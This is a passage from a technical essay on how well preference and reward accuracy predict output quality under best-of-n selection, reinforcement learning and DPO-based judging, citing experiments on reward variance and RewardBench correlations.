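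Late tokens can decide reward accuracy on a full pair. In the example used for LD-DPO, the chosen response scores higher only because of its last 40 tokens, so cutting both responses to 80 tokens reverses the order. When both responses are cut to the same length, totals and averages rank every pair the same way, for both the likelihood and the reference ratio. Measuring accuracy on truncated pairs would show how much of a disagreement between scores comes from length, but it would miss errors near the end, such as a wrong final answer in mathematics.

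### Choosing among samples and reinforcement learning

Preference accuracy has a closer connection to output quality when the score selects the output. In best-of-n selection, a model generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. A reward that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best of them, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

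This pattern also seems to hold for imperfect rewards. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from one 8B model on seven benchmarks. The correlation between average accuracy on RewardBench 2 and average performance on those benchmarks was 0.87. Selecting from too many responses is still risky, even with an accurate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger $n$ makes it easier to find responses that exploit a reward model's errors.

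The connection is much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B model with 17 of the reward models. Very inaccurate reward models produced poor policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the most accurate reward models failed to improve the policy, typically because they started from a different language model or used different training prompts.

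One explanation, from Razin, Wang and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning needs differences in reward among the responses the policy currently writes. If the rewards are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, however well the rewards rank those responses. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

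To test this, they used one reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five others to imitate its judgements. Each of the five was trained on a different share of responses written by the policy, with the rest from UltraFeedback. They also made a copy of the true reward that kept its ranking of responses but reduced the differences between their scores.

| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's own responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) | Reward variance |
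|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 66.0 | 63.0 | 0.630 |
| Trained on 50% own responses | 64.0 | 75.8 | 0.555 |
| Trained on 0% own responses | 58.7 | 76.2 | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100 | 100 | 0.256 |
| Flattened copy of the true reward | 100 | 100 | 0.111 |

The flattened copy improved a Pythia 2.8B policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Even the unflattened true reward improved the policy more slowly than some imitations did in the first couple of epochs. However, training for longer on an imitation could make the responses worse.

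The correlation between a reward's variance and the policy's improvement after one epoch was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy on UltraFeedback and improvement was −0.51. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison covers about half a dozen rewards, and the flattened copy, which had perfect accuracy and little improvement, strongly affects the result. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

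The table also shows that a reward's accuracy on a fixed dataset can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the policy's own responses. The reward trained only on UltraFeedback is the most accurate on UltraFeedback pairs and the least accurate on the policy's own pairs. Razin and colleagues found that rewards with this combination worked poorly for training policies.

These experiments mostly concern explicit rewards. The closest evidence for implicit rewards is Lin and colleagues' experiment in the previous section, where selecting new training responses with the implicit reward helped less than selecting them with an explicit one.

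### Which score for a writer, and which for a judge?

Ranking accuracy keeps only the order of two given texts, so a model can get every such order right and still write mostly bad responses. Chen and colleagues consider it more practical than reward accuracy because models sample from the policy, which does make the policy's probabilities important. *SimPO* makes a similar argument about the score used in training.

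Ranking accuracy measures behaviour directly only when the model has to choose between the two texts, as on a multiple-choice test. For open-ended writing, a developer can learn more by generating responses and having people or another model judge them. This takes more work, and the judges have their own biases.

Both scores become more informative when the pairs come from the policy itself. Suppose $q(y)$ is the quality of a response and $s(y)$ is any score. If one multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{a s(y)}$ and rescales, average quality initially changes at the rate

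$$\left.\frac{d}{da}\, \mathbb{E}[q(y)]\right|_{a=0} = \text{Cov}_{\pi}\big(q(y),\, s(y)\big)$$

If $s$ is the summed log-likelihood, this change makes likely responses more likely, roughly as lowering the sampling temperature does. If $s$ is the reference ratio, it moves the policy further in the direction training moved it. High accuracy on the model's own responses therefore suggests that a small change of this kind would help. Accuracy is only a rough guide because it ignores the sizes of the differences, and it doesn't measure how good the responses already are.

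When the model serves as a judge, the case for reward accuracy is stronger. Even for an ideal DPO policy, judging by likelihood adds the reference model's bias toward short or common text to the reward, while the implicit reward removes it. However, on RewardBench's Reasoning section, most of the 14 DPO models were more accurate when judging by likelihood. Someone choosing a judge should therefore compare both scores on pairs like those it will judge.

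*AgenticGen* (2026) trains a model to plan and draft video advertisements, using preference pairs that reflect business performance. It reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%, but the first figure uses the fine-tuned model's likelihood and the second uses the DPO model's implicit reward. The 57.4% is relevant to using the DPO model to choose between two drafts. Finding out whether the model now writes better advertisements would require comparing the performance of advertisements made from its own drafts with that of advertisements made from the earlier model's drafts.
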